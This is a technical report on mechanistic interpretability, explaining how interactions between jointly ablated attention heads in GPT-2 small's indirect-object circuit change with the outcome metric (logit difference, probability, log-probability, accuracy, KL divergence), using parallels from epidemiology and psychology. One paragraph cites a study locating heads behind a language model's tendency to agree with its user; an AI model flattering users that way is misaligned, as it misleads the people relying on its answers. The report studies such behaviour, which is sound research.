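# How the choice of outcome metric changes measured interactions between ablated transformer components

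## Removing two attention heads and comparing the damage

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. One of its basic experiments is ablation, in which a researcher switches off one component while the network runs and measures how much worse the output gets. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and in a transformer that component is often an attention head, a small unit that carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. If switching off a head makes the output much worse, the head presumably matters to the task.

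Removing one attention head at a time reveals little about how heads work together. To study that, researchers can remove two heads at once and compare the joint damage with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If the joint damage is larger, each head may have been compensating for the other. If it is smaller, the heads may be successive steps in one computation, so removing the second does little further damage once the first is gone. Interpretability papers draw such conclusions fairly often, but researchers measure damage in at least five ways, and the choice of measure can change the result of the comparison.

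### From heads to an answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each position it maintains a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The layers are either attention layers, which contain several heads each, or MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which process every position separately. Each head computes its output independently of the other heads in its layer and adds the result to the stream.

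After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: if z(v) is the logit of token v, then

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so only differences between logits matter to the prediction.

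Because the stream is a sum, the logits are roughly a sum too, with each head adding a fixed amount to the score of the right answer. This is only approximate because GPT-2 normalises the stream just before the unembedding, and later layers take the outputs of earlier heads as their input.

### What ablation replaces

Ablating an attention head means replacing its output during a forward pass while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Every later layer then computes its output from the altered residual stream, so the measured damage includes the effects of any changes in those layers. Sometimes they compensate for part of the ablation's effect, which is called self-repair.

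The crudest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the head's average output as a roughly constant background, and zero is an arbitrary value for it. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. The average doesn't depend on which name the head was outputting in a particular sentence, but it preserves the fact that the head outputs a name.

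One can also replace the head's output with its output on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to this technique, gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" with some activations taken from "The Louvre is in". The swap changes the landmark but not the language of the sentence or the fact that it concerns a location. The guide generally recommends this over zero or mean ablation, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to the states it enters on ordinary text.

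### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on joint ablation comes from one small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Wang and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The obvious wrong one is "John", the subject, whose name has already appeared twice.

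Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. A label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

The model starts to discard John at the second "John". Duplicate token heads, such as 0.1 and 3.0, attend from there to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, such as 5.5, produce the same signal indirectly. Previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) store the information that "John" came just before the word that follows the first "John", and the induction heads match the second "John" to that information. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject) then move the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the next group of heads attend less to John.

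The next group is the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, which raises the logit of "Mary". Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads make the model less confident, so that its mistakes add less to the training loss. The last group is eight backup name movers, which on the original account do not normally move the name but start to do so when the regular name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues found them while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out all three known ones at once and were surprised that the model's lead for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

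### Five ways to score the output

S is the set of ablated components, and z_S and P_S are the logits and probabilities from the run in which S is ablated. In the intact run, S is the empty set, ∅. Here the right answer r is "Mary" and the chosen wrong answer w is "John". The following five outcomes are in common use.

| Outcome | Value when S is ablated |
|---|---|
| Logit difference (margin) | z_S(r) − z_S(w) |
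| Probability | P_S(r) |
| Log-probability | ln P_S(r) |
| Accuracy | 1 if r has the highest logit, otherwise 0 |
| KL divergence from the intact run | Σᵥ P_∅(v) · ln [P_∅(v) / P_S(v)] |

The logit difference equals the difference between the log-probabilities of r and w, because the softmax denominators cancel, so it ignores every other token. Probability and log-probability depend on the whole vocabulary, and log-probability is the training loss with its sign reversed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) puts the intact distribution first in the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, and this report does the same. The KL divergence does not depend on which answer is right. It is zero when the ablated run matches the intact one and grows with any departure, including one that improves the model's performance.

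For intact GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues report a mean logit difference of 3.56 and a mean probability of 49% for the indirect object. If the indirect object and the subject were the only possible tokens, a logit difference of 3.56 would give the indirect object a probability of about 97%, so the model must assign much of its probability to other tokens. Accuracy also depends on which tokens are compared. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranks the indirect object above the subject on 99.3% of prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The second figure is probably lower because the indirect object had to outrank every other token, rather than only the subject, to count as correct.

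### Four runs and one subtraction

Measuring an interaction between heads A and B takes four runs on the same prompts: intact, A ablated, B ablated, both ablated. Let Y(S) be the outcome when S is ablated, arranged so that higher is better (for KL divergence, Y is minus the divergence). The damage is the fall from the intact run,

D(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S),

and the interaction is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate ones,

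I(A,B) = D(AB) − D(A) − D(B).

The damage is additive if I is zero, superadditive if I is positive, and subadditive if I is negative. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the same subtraction to the whole vector of logits.

The interaction I can also be written as [D(AB) − D(B)] − D(A), which is often more useful. This is the damage from ablating A once B is gone, minus the damage from ablating A in the intact model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Ablating the backup head 10.2 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.05, but ablating it when the name movers are already gone lowers it by 0.31. The interaction between 10.2 and the name movers, taken as one group, is therefore +0.26.

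Researchers usually average over many prompts. Because I is calculated using only addition and subtraction, computing it from the average outcomes gives the same result as computing it for each prompt and then averaging. The two methods can give different results for the ratio D(AB) / [D(A) + D(B)], which many papers report alongside I or in place of it. The ratio also becomes erratic when D(A) and D(B) are both close to zero or cancel each other.

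### Removing is the opposite of adding

The sign of I belongs to removal, and it flips when the experiment runs the other way. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which components can feed a later one, and borrow the names from electronics. In an OR gate either component is enough. In an AND gate both must be present. In an ADDER the contributions sum. Score success as 1 and failure as 0, and let each half of the ADDER be worth ½:

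| Structure | Neither head | One head | Both heads | Interaction when removing | Interaction when adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |
| ADDER | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 − ½ − ½ = 0 | 1 − ½ − ½ = 0 |

When two heads can each do the whole job, removing either one does no damage because the other is still there. Removing both severely hurts performance, so the damage is superadditive. If the same two heads both start switched off, switching on either one restores full performance and switching on the other adds nothing, so the benefit is subadditive.

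Measuring the interaction by restoring heads instead of ablating them changes only its sign, on any outcome scale, provided both measurements use the same four runs. The ablation interaction is I(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(∅) − Y(AB). Starting from the run with both heads ablated, restoring A alone changes the outcome by Y(B) − Y(AB), restoring B alone changes it by Y(A) − Y(AB), and restoring both changes it by Y(∅) − Y(AB). The joint change minus the two separate changes is Y(∅) + Y(AB) − Y(A) − Y(B), which is −I(A,B).

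Experiments that add components back usually start from a run on a corrupted prompt, where the corruption affects every component, not just A and B. Their four runs therefore differ from the four used when removing components, so one result is no longer the negative of the other.

A single paper can use both sign conventions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues define xINT, which for a pair of heads is exactly I(A,B), and INT, which is between one head and everything that bypasses it and has the adding sign. Head 10.2 has a positive xINT with the name movers and a slightly negative INT (−0.07) with the rest of the model. The two values needn't match because the partners differ, but a reader who missed the change of convention could think they contradict each other.

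The words "synergy" and "redundancy" add to the confusion. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) calls superadditive damage "synergy", which it interprets as coupling between components, and calls subadditive damage "redundancy". Under these definitions, two interchangeable heads show synergy, although most people would call them redundant. The backup name movers are the standard example of redundant heads in a language model, and when Gong and colleagues removed them along with the name movers, the damage to the margin was 1.9 times the sum of the individual damages. If an experimenter added heads instead of removing them, the AND gate would show synergy.

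*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, also labels subadditive damage "redundancy". Removing the study's most extreme pair of heads together lowers the mean logit difference by 0.732, while the drops from removing each head separately add up to 2.244. At least one of the heads must therefore cause a drop of 1.122 or more on its own, which is more than the pair causes together. That is odd if the two heads can stand in for each other. Subadditive damage also occurs when one head plainly depends on another. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found it in all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head that feeds it.

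*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses the same two words in another sense, to describe the information that heads carry. It measures damage separately, with KL divergence. The paper predicts that damaging redundant heads will have little effect, because redundancy provides robustness. When removing each head alone does little damage, I goes up, whereas in the particle-physics study redundancy would correspond to a negative I. The neutral terms superadditive and subadditive describe only the result of the subtraction.

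### One pair of heads, five verdicts

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, right and wrong. Heads A and B each contribute 2.5 to the margin m, whether or not the other is present, and the rest of the model contributes −1. The margin is then 4 with both heads intact, 1.5 with either one removed, and −1 with both removed. With two answers, the softmax gives the right answer a probability of P(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), and every other outcome can also be calculated from m.

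| Outcome | Intact | One head removed | Both removed | D(A) + D(B) | D(AB) | I(A,B) | Joint ÷ summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 1.5 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Probability | 0.982 | 0.818 | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.713 | +0.384 | 2.17 |
| Log-probability | −0.018 | −0.201 | −1.313 | 0.367 | 1.295 | +0.929 | 3.53 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.138 | 1.205 | 0.277 | 1.205 | +0.929 | 4.36 |
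| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | undefined |

(The last two columns come from unrounded values.)

The heads do not interact when damage is measured in logit difference. In probability, removing both does more than twice the summed damage of removing each alone, and in KL divergence more than four times. Accuracy gives the most extreme result. Removing either head alone leaves it unchanged, since a margin of 1.5 still puts the right answer on top, but removing both takes the model from perfect to useless. By construction, neither head responds to the loss of the other, yet someone with only the accuracy figures would conclude that A and B are perfect backups for each other.

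Real experiments show a pattern similar to the accuracy row. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that handle both images and text, in cases where the picture contradicts what the model learned in training. One experiment ablated a group of 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B that promote the learned answer. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating the group flipped the model's prediction, ablating any one of its heads alone did not. The paper uses this percentage to measure redundancy. But it also reports that single ablations lowered the learned answer's margin by between 0.2 and 1.7, so individual heads made contributions that a count of flipped answers doesn't capture.

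*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) uses KL divergence in a similar way to study the heads behind a language model's tendency to agree with its user. It compares the joint KL divergence of a group of ten heads with the sum of their separate divergences. The ratio is close to 1 for one form of the behaviour and between 1.27 and 1.48 for two others, which the paper interprets as a sign of dependencies between heads. That may well be right, but the table above has a ratio of 4.36 for two heads with no dependency, so a ratio above 1 isn't enough to establish one.

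Zhang and Nanda found the same kind of excess when restoring components rather than removing them. They restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once in the larger GPT-2 XL and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer singly. With probability as the outcome, the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. They suggest that the layers may jointly perform some computation that none performs alone, or that restoring a whole window keeps corrupted information from flowing through it. Based on the table, some of the excess may instead come from measuring in probability. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since they typically saw an excess of at least 20% across the outcomes they tried.

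All five conclusions in the table come from the same four runs of the same model, so they disagree because of the outcome metric, not the heads. When removing a real pair of heads together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, how much of the excess is due to the heads, and how much to the choice of metric?

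## Why an interaction depends on the scale of measurement

Epidemiologists and psychologists encountered this problem decades before transformer ablation experiments began. They study pairs of factors, such as smoking and asbestos exposure, that can each be present or absent. Each pair gives four cells, just as keeping or ablating each of two heads gives four runs. They calculate the interaction with the same subtraction, and they have worked out fairly precisely which conclusions depend on the units of the outcome.

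### Smoking, asbestos and lung cancer

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, start from lung cancer risks that Hilt and colleagues published in 1986:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.0011 | 0.0067 |
| Smoker | 0.0095 | 0.0450 |

Smoking alone adds 0.0084 to the risk and asbestos alone adds 0.0056. If the two effects added, a smoker exposed to asbestos would have a risk of 0.0011 + 0.0084 + 0.0056 = 0.0151. The actual risk is 0.0450, about three times as high, so the interaction on this measure is +0.0299.

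Epidemiologists also compare risks by dividing them. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so if the effects multiplied, both together would raise it about 53-fold. The actual figure is about 41, or 0.78 times the expected one, so on this measure the combination does somewhat less harm than expected. The two measures would have disagreed in the same way for any joint risk between 0.0151 and 0.0579.

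Multiplying risks is the same as adding their logarithms, so the second comparison is the usual subtraction done on log risk. It gives ln 0.78, or about −0.25. The interaction is therefore positive in probability and negative in log-probability, two of the five outcomes that researchers use for ablation.

Two factors that both matter can never be additive on both of these scales. Let p₀₀ be the risk with neither factor, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the risks with one of them, and p₁₁ the risk with both. Write p₁₀ = p₀₀ + a and p₀₁ = p₀₀ + b. If the risks add exactly, p₁₁ = p₀₀ + a + b. For the risk ratios to multiply exactly, p₁₁/p₀₀ must equal (p₁₀/p₀₀)(p₀₁/p₀₀), which means that p₁₁p₀₀ = p₁₀p₀₁. But

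p₁₀p₀₁ − p₁₁p₀₀ = (p₀₀ + a)(p₀₀ + b) − p₀₀(p₀₀ + a + b) = ab,

and ab is zero only if a or b is zero. When both factors raise the risk, ab is positive, so risks that add exactly always fall short of multiplying.

VanderWeele and Knol give one example of an interaction that appears only on the multiplicative scale and one that appears only on the additive scale. In the first, the risk is 0.02 with neither factor, 0.07 with the first alone, 0.05 with the second alone and 0.10 with both. The effects add exactly, but the joint risk ratio is 5, while multiplying the separate ratios gives 8.75. If the 0.07 becomes 0.04, the ratios multiply exactly, but the additive interaction is +0.03. They conclude that saying two factors interact on some scale is relatively uninteresting, because it means only that both have an effect.

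Choosing between probability and logits can reverse the conclusion about an interaction too. *Issues With Interactions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) simulates a company testing whether a mentoring programme stops remote and on-site employees from quitting. The table includes the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which equals the logit difference when there are only two possible answers.

| | Quit without mentoring | Quit with mentoring | Fall in log-odds | Fall in probability | Relative fall |
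|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 4.5% | 1.1% | 1.46 | 3.4 points | 76% |
| On site | 46.0% | 32.1% | 0.59 | 13.9 points | 30% |

Mentoring reduces quitting more among remote staff when the effect is measured in log-odds or relative terms, but more among on-site staff when it is measured in percentage points. Few remote staff quit without mentoring, so even a very effective programme could not lower their quitting rate by more than 4.5 percentage points.

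### Probability as a sign of something else

These disagreements matter more because psychologists usually want to use the number they measure to learn about something else. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that the probability of a correct response is interesting only for what it reflects about some component of a theory, such as the quality of the information a person has stored. To infer that quality from the probability, a researcher has to assume some mapping between them. Most theories of memory assume only that the mapping is monotonic, meaning that better information produces more correct responses.

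Loftus's example is an experiment on forgetting in which people recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Suppose that recall falls from 90% to 80% in the first condition and from 60% to 20% in the second. It is tempting to conclude that people forget faster in the second condition. Loftus drew four possible mappings from quality to recall, one straight and three that flatten out as quality rises, and showed that the conclusion holds under only two of them. The following formulas behave like his four curves, with p for recall and q for quality:

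| Assumed mapping | Fall in q, first condition | Fall in q, second condition | Faster forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = q | 0.10 | 0.40 | Second |
| p = √q | 0.17 | 0.32 | Second |
| p = 1 − exp(−q) | 0.69 | 0.69 | Neither |
| p = 1 − exp(−√q) | 2.71 | 0.79 | First |

All four mappings fit the recall data perfectly, so running the same experiment on more people would not help choose between them. Under every mapping, though, quality is higher in the first condition and declines over time. These two conclusions depend only on which of two probabilities is larger, which an increasing function can't change.

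Partial knowledge of the mapping helps in some cases. If a researcher knows that the curve flattens as quality rises, a gap between conditions that widens towards high probabilities must also widen in quality. A gap that narrows towards high probabilities, as in the example, remains ambiguous. Loftus found that knowing the curve is S-shaped is no better than knowing it is monotonic, because an S bends upwards in one part and downwards in the other.

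### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

An interaction is removable if some strictly increasing transformation of the outcome makes the factors' effects exactly additive. Such a transformation can stretch or squeeze parts of the scale, but it never reorders different outcomes or makes them equal. It therefore can't remove a crossover interaction, in which a factor helps in one state of the other factor and hurts in the other state.

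A strictly increasing rescaling can make a two-by-two table additive exactly when each factor's effect is positive at both levels of the other factor, negative at both, or zero at both.

To prove this, let Y(∅), Y(A), Y(B) and Y(AB) be the outcomes with neither factor, A alone, B alone and both. Suppose first that a strictly increasing function g makes them additive. Then A changes the rescaled outcome by the same amount with or without B:

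g(Y(A)) − g(Y(∅)) = g(Y(AB)) − g(Y(B)).

Since g preserves order, each side has the same sign as the corresponding difference before rescaling. So Y(A) − Y(∅) and Y(AB) − Y(B) are both positive, both negative or both zero. The same is true of Y(B) − Y(∅) and Y(AB) − Y(A).

Now suppose that the signs are consistent. If A has no effect at either level of B, then Y(A) = Y(∅) and Y(AB) = Y(B), and the table is already additive. The same is true if B never has an effect. Otherwise both factors always push the outcome in a constant direction, so one corner of the table holds the lowest value, the opposite corner holds the highest, and the other two values lie strictly between them. Call the values l < m₁ ≤ m₂ < h. Additivity requires only that

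g(l) + g(h) = g(m₁) + g(m₂).

Setting g to 0, 1, 2 and 3 at l, m₁, m₂ and h satisfies this, because 0 + 3 = 1 + 2. If m₁ and m₂ are equal, the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 work. Connecting these points with straight lines and extending the lines beyond them at both ends gives a strictly increasing function over the whole scale.

The smoking data pass the test, since each exposure raises the risk whether or not the other is present. If the four risks are rescaled to 0, 1, 2 and 3, asbestos always adds 1 and smoking always adds 2. But any highest value above 2 would preserve the order of the risks. Setting it to 10 would make the interaction strongly positive, and setting it to 2.5 would make it negative. When both effects have consistent, nonzero signs, the order of the four outcomes therefore does not determine the sign of the interaction.

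An increasing transformation of the metric cannot remove a crossover interaction, in which ablating one component has opposite effects depending on whether another is present. Suppose that a model's logit difference is 4 when intact, 3 without head A, 1 without head B and 2 without both. Removing A lowers the logit difference when B is present and raises it when B is gone. Any increasing transformation keeps 3 below 4 and 2 above 1, so A's effect cannot be the same in both states. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a statistical review, makes the same point about medical treatments. If it is right that an interaction removable by rescaling cannot reverse the average effect, then a treatment that helps men and harms women on average must interact with sex under every increasing transformation of the outcome.

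The test can also be stated in terms of size. Ablating A has an effect of D(A) when B is intact and D(AB) − D(B) when B is ablated. The sum of these effects is A's total effect, and the second minus the first is the interaction I. Two numbers have the same nonzero sign exactly when their sum is larger in absolute value than their difference. An interaction is therefore removable if it is smaller in absolute value than the total effect of each head. This fits the conclusion of Garcia Marques (2014), which develops Loftus's argument, that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two analysis is always uninterpretable.

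Consistent signs are no longer enough when both factors have three or more levels, as they might if a researcher ablated heads by degrees. Loftus gives this table of response probabilities:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

No rescaling can make every cell the sum of a row value and a column value, even though every row rises from left to right and every column falls from top to bottom. Suppose one did. Since 0.70 is above 0.65, r + b > q + c. Since 0.45 is above 0.35, q + a > p + b. Adding these and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c. But the table has 0.50 for r + a and 0.55 for p + c, which requires r + a < p + c, a contradiction.

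The two-by-two proof concerns four numbers, which may be averages over many prompts. Transforming each prompt's outcome before averaging is different from transforming the averages, and it can change which of two averages is larger.

### When one effect is exactly zero

Suppose that removing head A has no effect while B is present but does damage once B is gone. By the test above, no strictly increasing transformation can remove this interaction. Loftus counted such cases as interpretable. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, put them in a separate category, "borderline nonremovable", because they depend on the effect being exactly zero while B is present. If removing A did even slight damage in that state, the interaction would be removable, and a statistical test that fails to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Small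 differences are especially hard to detect when performance is at chance or close to perfect.

The two invented heads in the previous section show why the extra category is useful. Their contributions to the logit difference added, but their interaction in accuracy, taken at face value, is nonremovable because removing either head alone had no effect. This does not contradict the proof, because accuracy is not a strictly increasing function of the logit difference. It gives margins of 4 and 1.5 the same score, which is why each removal appeared to have no effect.

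Real backup heads can be close to this borderline. In GPT-2 small, removing head 10.2 does damage with or without the name movers. Removing it alone causes a drop of 0.05, and the classification depends on whether that drop is distinguishable from zero.

Wagenmakers and colleagues suspected that most psychologists had forgotten, or never learned, that interactions can be removable. They surveyed 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, including 36 PhD students and 19 professors. Each respondent saw graphs of three experiments, which showed a crossover, a borderline and a removable interaction. The graphs showed an outcome, such as the proportion of words recalled, but the accompanying claims were about an underlying process, such as long-term memory. About two-thirds of respondents agreed with the claim in the crossover case, but so did about half in the removable case. Only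 four of the 100 recognised the removable interaction as removable, even though the scoring was generous. According to the survey's supplement, *Accompanying Materials for “On the Interpretation of Uninterpretable Interactions”*, any answer that mentioned a possible nonlinear relation between theory and measurement counted as correct.

The convenience sample came from a single department and a seminar on formal models, where one would expect more awareness than usual. The findings were similar for published work. None of 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks mentioned that a transformation can remove some interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues classed only four of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as nonremovable. They judged 31 of the 66 by eye because the articles didn't report the necessary tests.

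### False interactions in simulated data

How often does the wrong scale produce an interaction in practice? Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, investigated this with data in which they knew the right answer. They drew two independent predictors, x and z, from normal distributions and combined them into a score

C = b₀ + b₁x + b₂z.

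The model for the score C has no xz term, so the true interaction on the scale of C is always zero. The researchers converted these scores into four kinds of outcome: yes-or-no answers, counts, scores with a floor, and scores on an unevenly stretched scale. They then fitted an ordinary linear regression with an added xz term and recorded how often the interaction was significant. Each setting had 10,000 simulated data sets of 250 to 1,000 observations.

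A sound test at the usual 5% threshold should report an interaction in 5% of data sets that have no true interaction. For yes-or-no outcomes, linear regression had an appropriate error rate when the intercept b₀ was 0 and about half of the answers were "yes". When b₀ was 2 and about 88% were "yes", its estimates were heavily biased. With b₁ and b₂ both equal to 1, its error rate was too high at every sample size once more than 75% of answers were "yes". The problem was milder in small samples when the predictors had weaker effects. Logistic regression, which matches how the yes-or-no data arose, stayed at the 5% rate throughout.

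The algebra shows where the false interaction comes from. The logistic function turns C into a probability, and near C = 0 it is approximately

P(yes) = 1/2 + C/4 − C³/48 + …

Multiplying out the cube gives a term −(1/8)b₀b₁b₂xz. The probability therefore contains the product xz even though C does not, and xz shows up as an interaction in a linear regression. This term disappears when b₀ is 0, which is why balanced answers caused so little trouble. Counts depend on C through an exponential, and its expansion contains b₁b₂xz even when b₀ is 0. For counts and for scores with a floor, a regression designed for that kind of outcome largely solved the problem. The stretched scale had no such remedy to test, because a researcher with real data would seldom know how the scale was stretched.

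Larger samples made the errors more frequent. *The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) gives a small example that helps explain why. Three cells of a table have success rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, where 0.6 is the rate with neither factor. No interaction would mean a fourth rate of 0.5 if the differences in probability add, 0.4 if the ratios multiply, and about 0.53 if the log-odds add. Suppose the true rate is 0.53. A small experiment might not distinguish this from 0.5, but a large enough one will, and a researcher working in probabilities will then report an interaction with great confidence.

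Domingue and colleagues cite a real case of the same disagreement. Coleman and colleagues (2020) studied whether genetic risk for depression interacts with exposure to trauma, and found a significant interaction with a linear model but not with a logistic one.

Domingue and colleagues can call their simulated interactions false because they generated the data on the scale of C. The differences in probability were real, and a linear regression correctly detected that they varied, but it would be a mistake to treat that variation as evidence about C. Likewise, averaging over more prompts in an ablation experiment can make the estimated interaction in probability more precise without making it better evidence of an interaction in the logits.

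### Scales that matter in themselves

Removable interactions can still be meaningful. Wagenmakers and colleagues borrow an example from Loftus about a 100-kilometre drive. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. The increase in speed is the same both times, so the difference in time saved is removable. But that difference still matters to a driver who wants to arrive early.

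They accept this for psychology as well. They agreed with a reviewer that it is useful to know whether older people forget more over a week of what they learned than younger people do. But they object to treating an interaction in the observed data as an interaction in the underlying process.

Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision being made. If their imaginary company wants to prevent as many resignations as possible now, it should mentor on-site staff, because the fall in probability is larger there. If it expects on-site quitting rates to return to normal later and wants to reduce job dissatisfaction, it should mentor remote staff, because the fall in log-odds is larger there. Similarly, in public health, differences in risk show where a limited supply of treatment would help the most people.

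A scale that removes an interaction needs justification too. *Interpretation of interaction* notes that taking cube roots might make a set of data additive, but would be a poor basis for interpreting the data unless the original measurement was a volume. In the smoking data, raising every risk to the power 0.074 makes the effects of smoking and asbestos almost exactly additive, but it is hard to think of anything the resulting number would measure. The proof above guarantees that a scale that removes the interaction exists whenever the signs are consistent, so finding one is weak evidence that the factors act independently.

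Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that there is always one proper scale. Psychologists often explain reaction times with a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. The speed of this build-up, called the drift rate, seems closer to the mental process than the reaction time is. But the drift rate may itself depend nonlinearly on the firing of neurons, so effects that add at one level may interact at the next. They advise trying several plausible transformations to see whether the pattern persists. They also suggest matching groups on their starting level of performance, which makes any nonremovable interaction easier to observe.

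Loftus could only guess how memory mapped to correct answers, but researchers who study language models can read a model's logits and calculate every probability from them. It is still debatable whether logits are the best level for describing what attention heads do, as it was for drift rates. But researchers can calculate the part of an interaction that comes from converting logits into another outcome.

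## Probability, log-probability and accuracy as functions of the logit difference

If a model has only two possible answers, probability, log-probability and accuracy are each a function f of the logit difference. We can therefore split an interaction into a part already present in the logits and a part that f creates.

### The curvature rule

Let L be the logit difference in the intact run. Suppose that ablating head A alone lowers it by a, ablating B alone lowers it by b, and ablating both lowers it by a + b + i, so that i is the interaction on the scale of the logit difference. The interaction in the outcome f(L) is then

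I_f = f(L − a) + f(L − b) − f(L) − f(L − a − b − i).

For small effects, a Taylor expansion replaces f(L − x) with f(L) − f′(L)x + ½f″(L)x². The f(L) terms cancel, and the terms in f′ leave f′(L)·i. The squares leave ½f″(L)[a² + b² − (a + b)²], which is −f″(L)ab, if one ignores the smaller products that contain i. So

I_f ≈ f′(L)·i − f″(L)·ab.

The term f′(L)·i is the interaction in the logits, converted to the units of the new outcome by the slope of f. The scale term, −f″(L)·ab, depends on the curvature of f and the sizes of the two separate effects. Unless f is linear, the scale term can be nonzero even when the heads do not interact in the logits (i = 0).

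Econometricians have long had the same formula. Norton, Wang and Ai (2004), in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, consider a probability F that depends on two variables with coefficients β₁ and β₂, and on their product with coefficient β₁₂. The interaction in the probability is

β₁₂F′ + (β₁ + β₁₂x₂)(β₂ + β₁₂x₁)F″.

If x₁ and x₂ record whether each head is ablated, the coefficients are −a, −b and −i. At the intact run, the formula gives −i·F′ + ab·F″. This is the curvature rule with its sign reversed, because the formula measures the change in the outcome rather than the damage. The interaction can be nonzero when β₁₂ is zero, and its sign can differ from one observation to the next. An earlier review by Ai and Norton found 72 articles in 13 economics journals that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and none of them interpreted the coefficient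 correctly.

The rule above is an approximation, and real ablations can have large effects. When i is zero there is an exact version:

I_f = −∫₀ᵃ ∫₀ᵇ f″(L − s − t) dt ds.

So the scale term depends on the curvature of f over the whole range from the intact logit difference down to the logit difference with both heads ablated. If f curves in the same direction throughout that range, the curvature determines the term's sign, however large the effects are. When i is not zero, the exact interaction also includes f(L − a − b) − f(L − a − b − i), which has the same sign as i for any increasing f.

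### Probability

With two answers, p = 1/(1 + exp(−L)). Its slope is p(1 − p) and its curvature is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so the scale term is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)ab.

If both ablations do little damage, the interaction in probability is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below 0.5. The S-shaped curve flattens towards the top, so when p is high, the model loses little probability from the first removal and much more from the second. When p is already low, the model loses most of its remaining probability from the first removal, leaving little to lose from the second.

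In the first section, the two invented heads, each contributing 2.5 to the logit difference, looked strongly superadditive in probability when the intact margin was 4. The next table keeps the same heads and changes only the contribution of the rest of the model. The ratios compare the damage from ablating both heads together with the sum of the damages from ablating each one alone.

| Intact margin | P(right), intact | One head removed | Both removed | Ratio in probability | Ratio in log-probability |
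|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.731 | 4.96 | 5.70 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.818 | 0.269 | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.076 | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.58 | 1.14 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 1.02 |

At an intact margin of 0, the joint damage in probability is 0.58 of the sum. Although neither head has changed, a researcher who used the subtraction to classify heads would call this pair backups at a margin of 4 and successive steps of one computation at a margin of 0.

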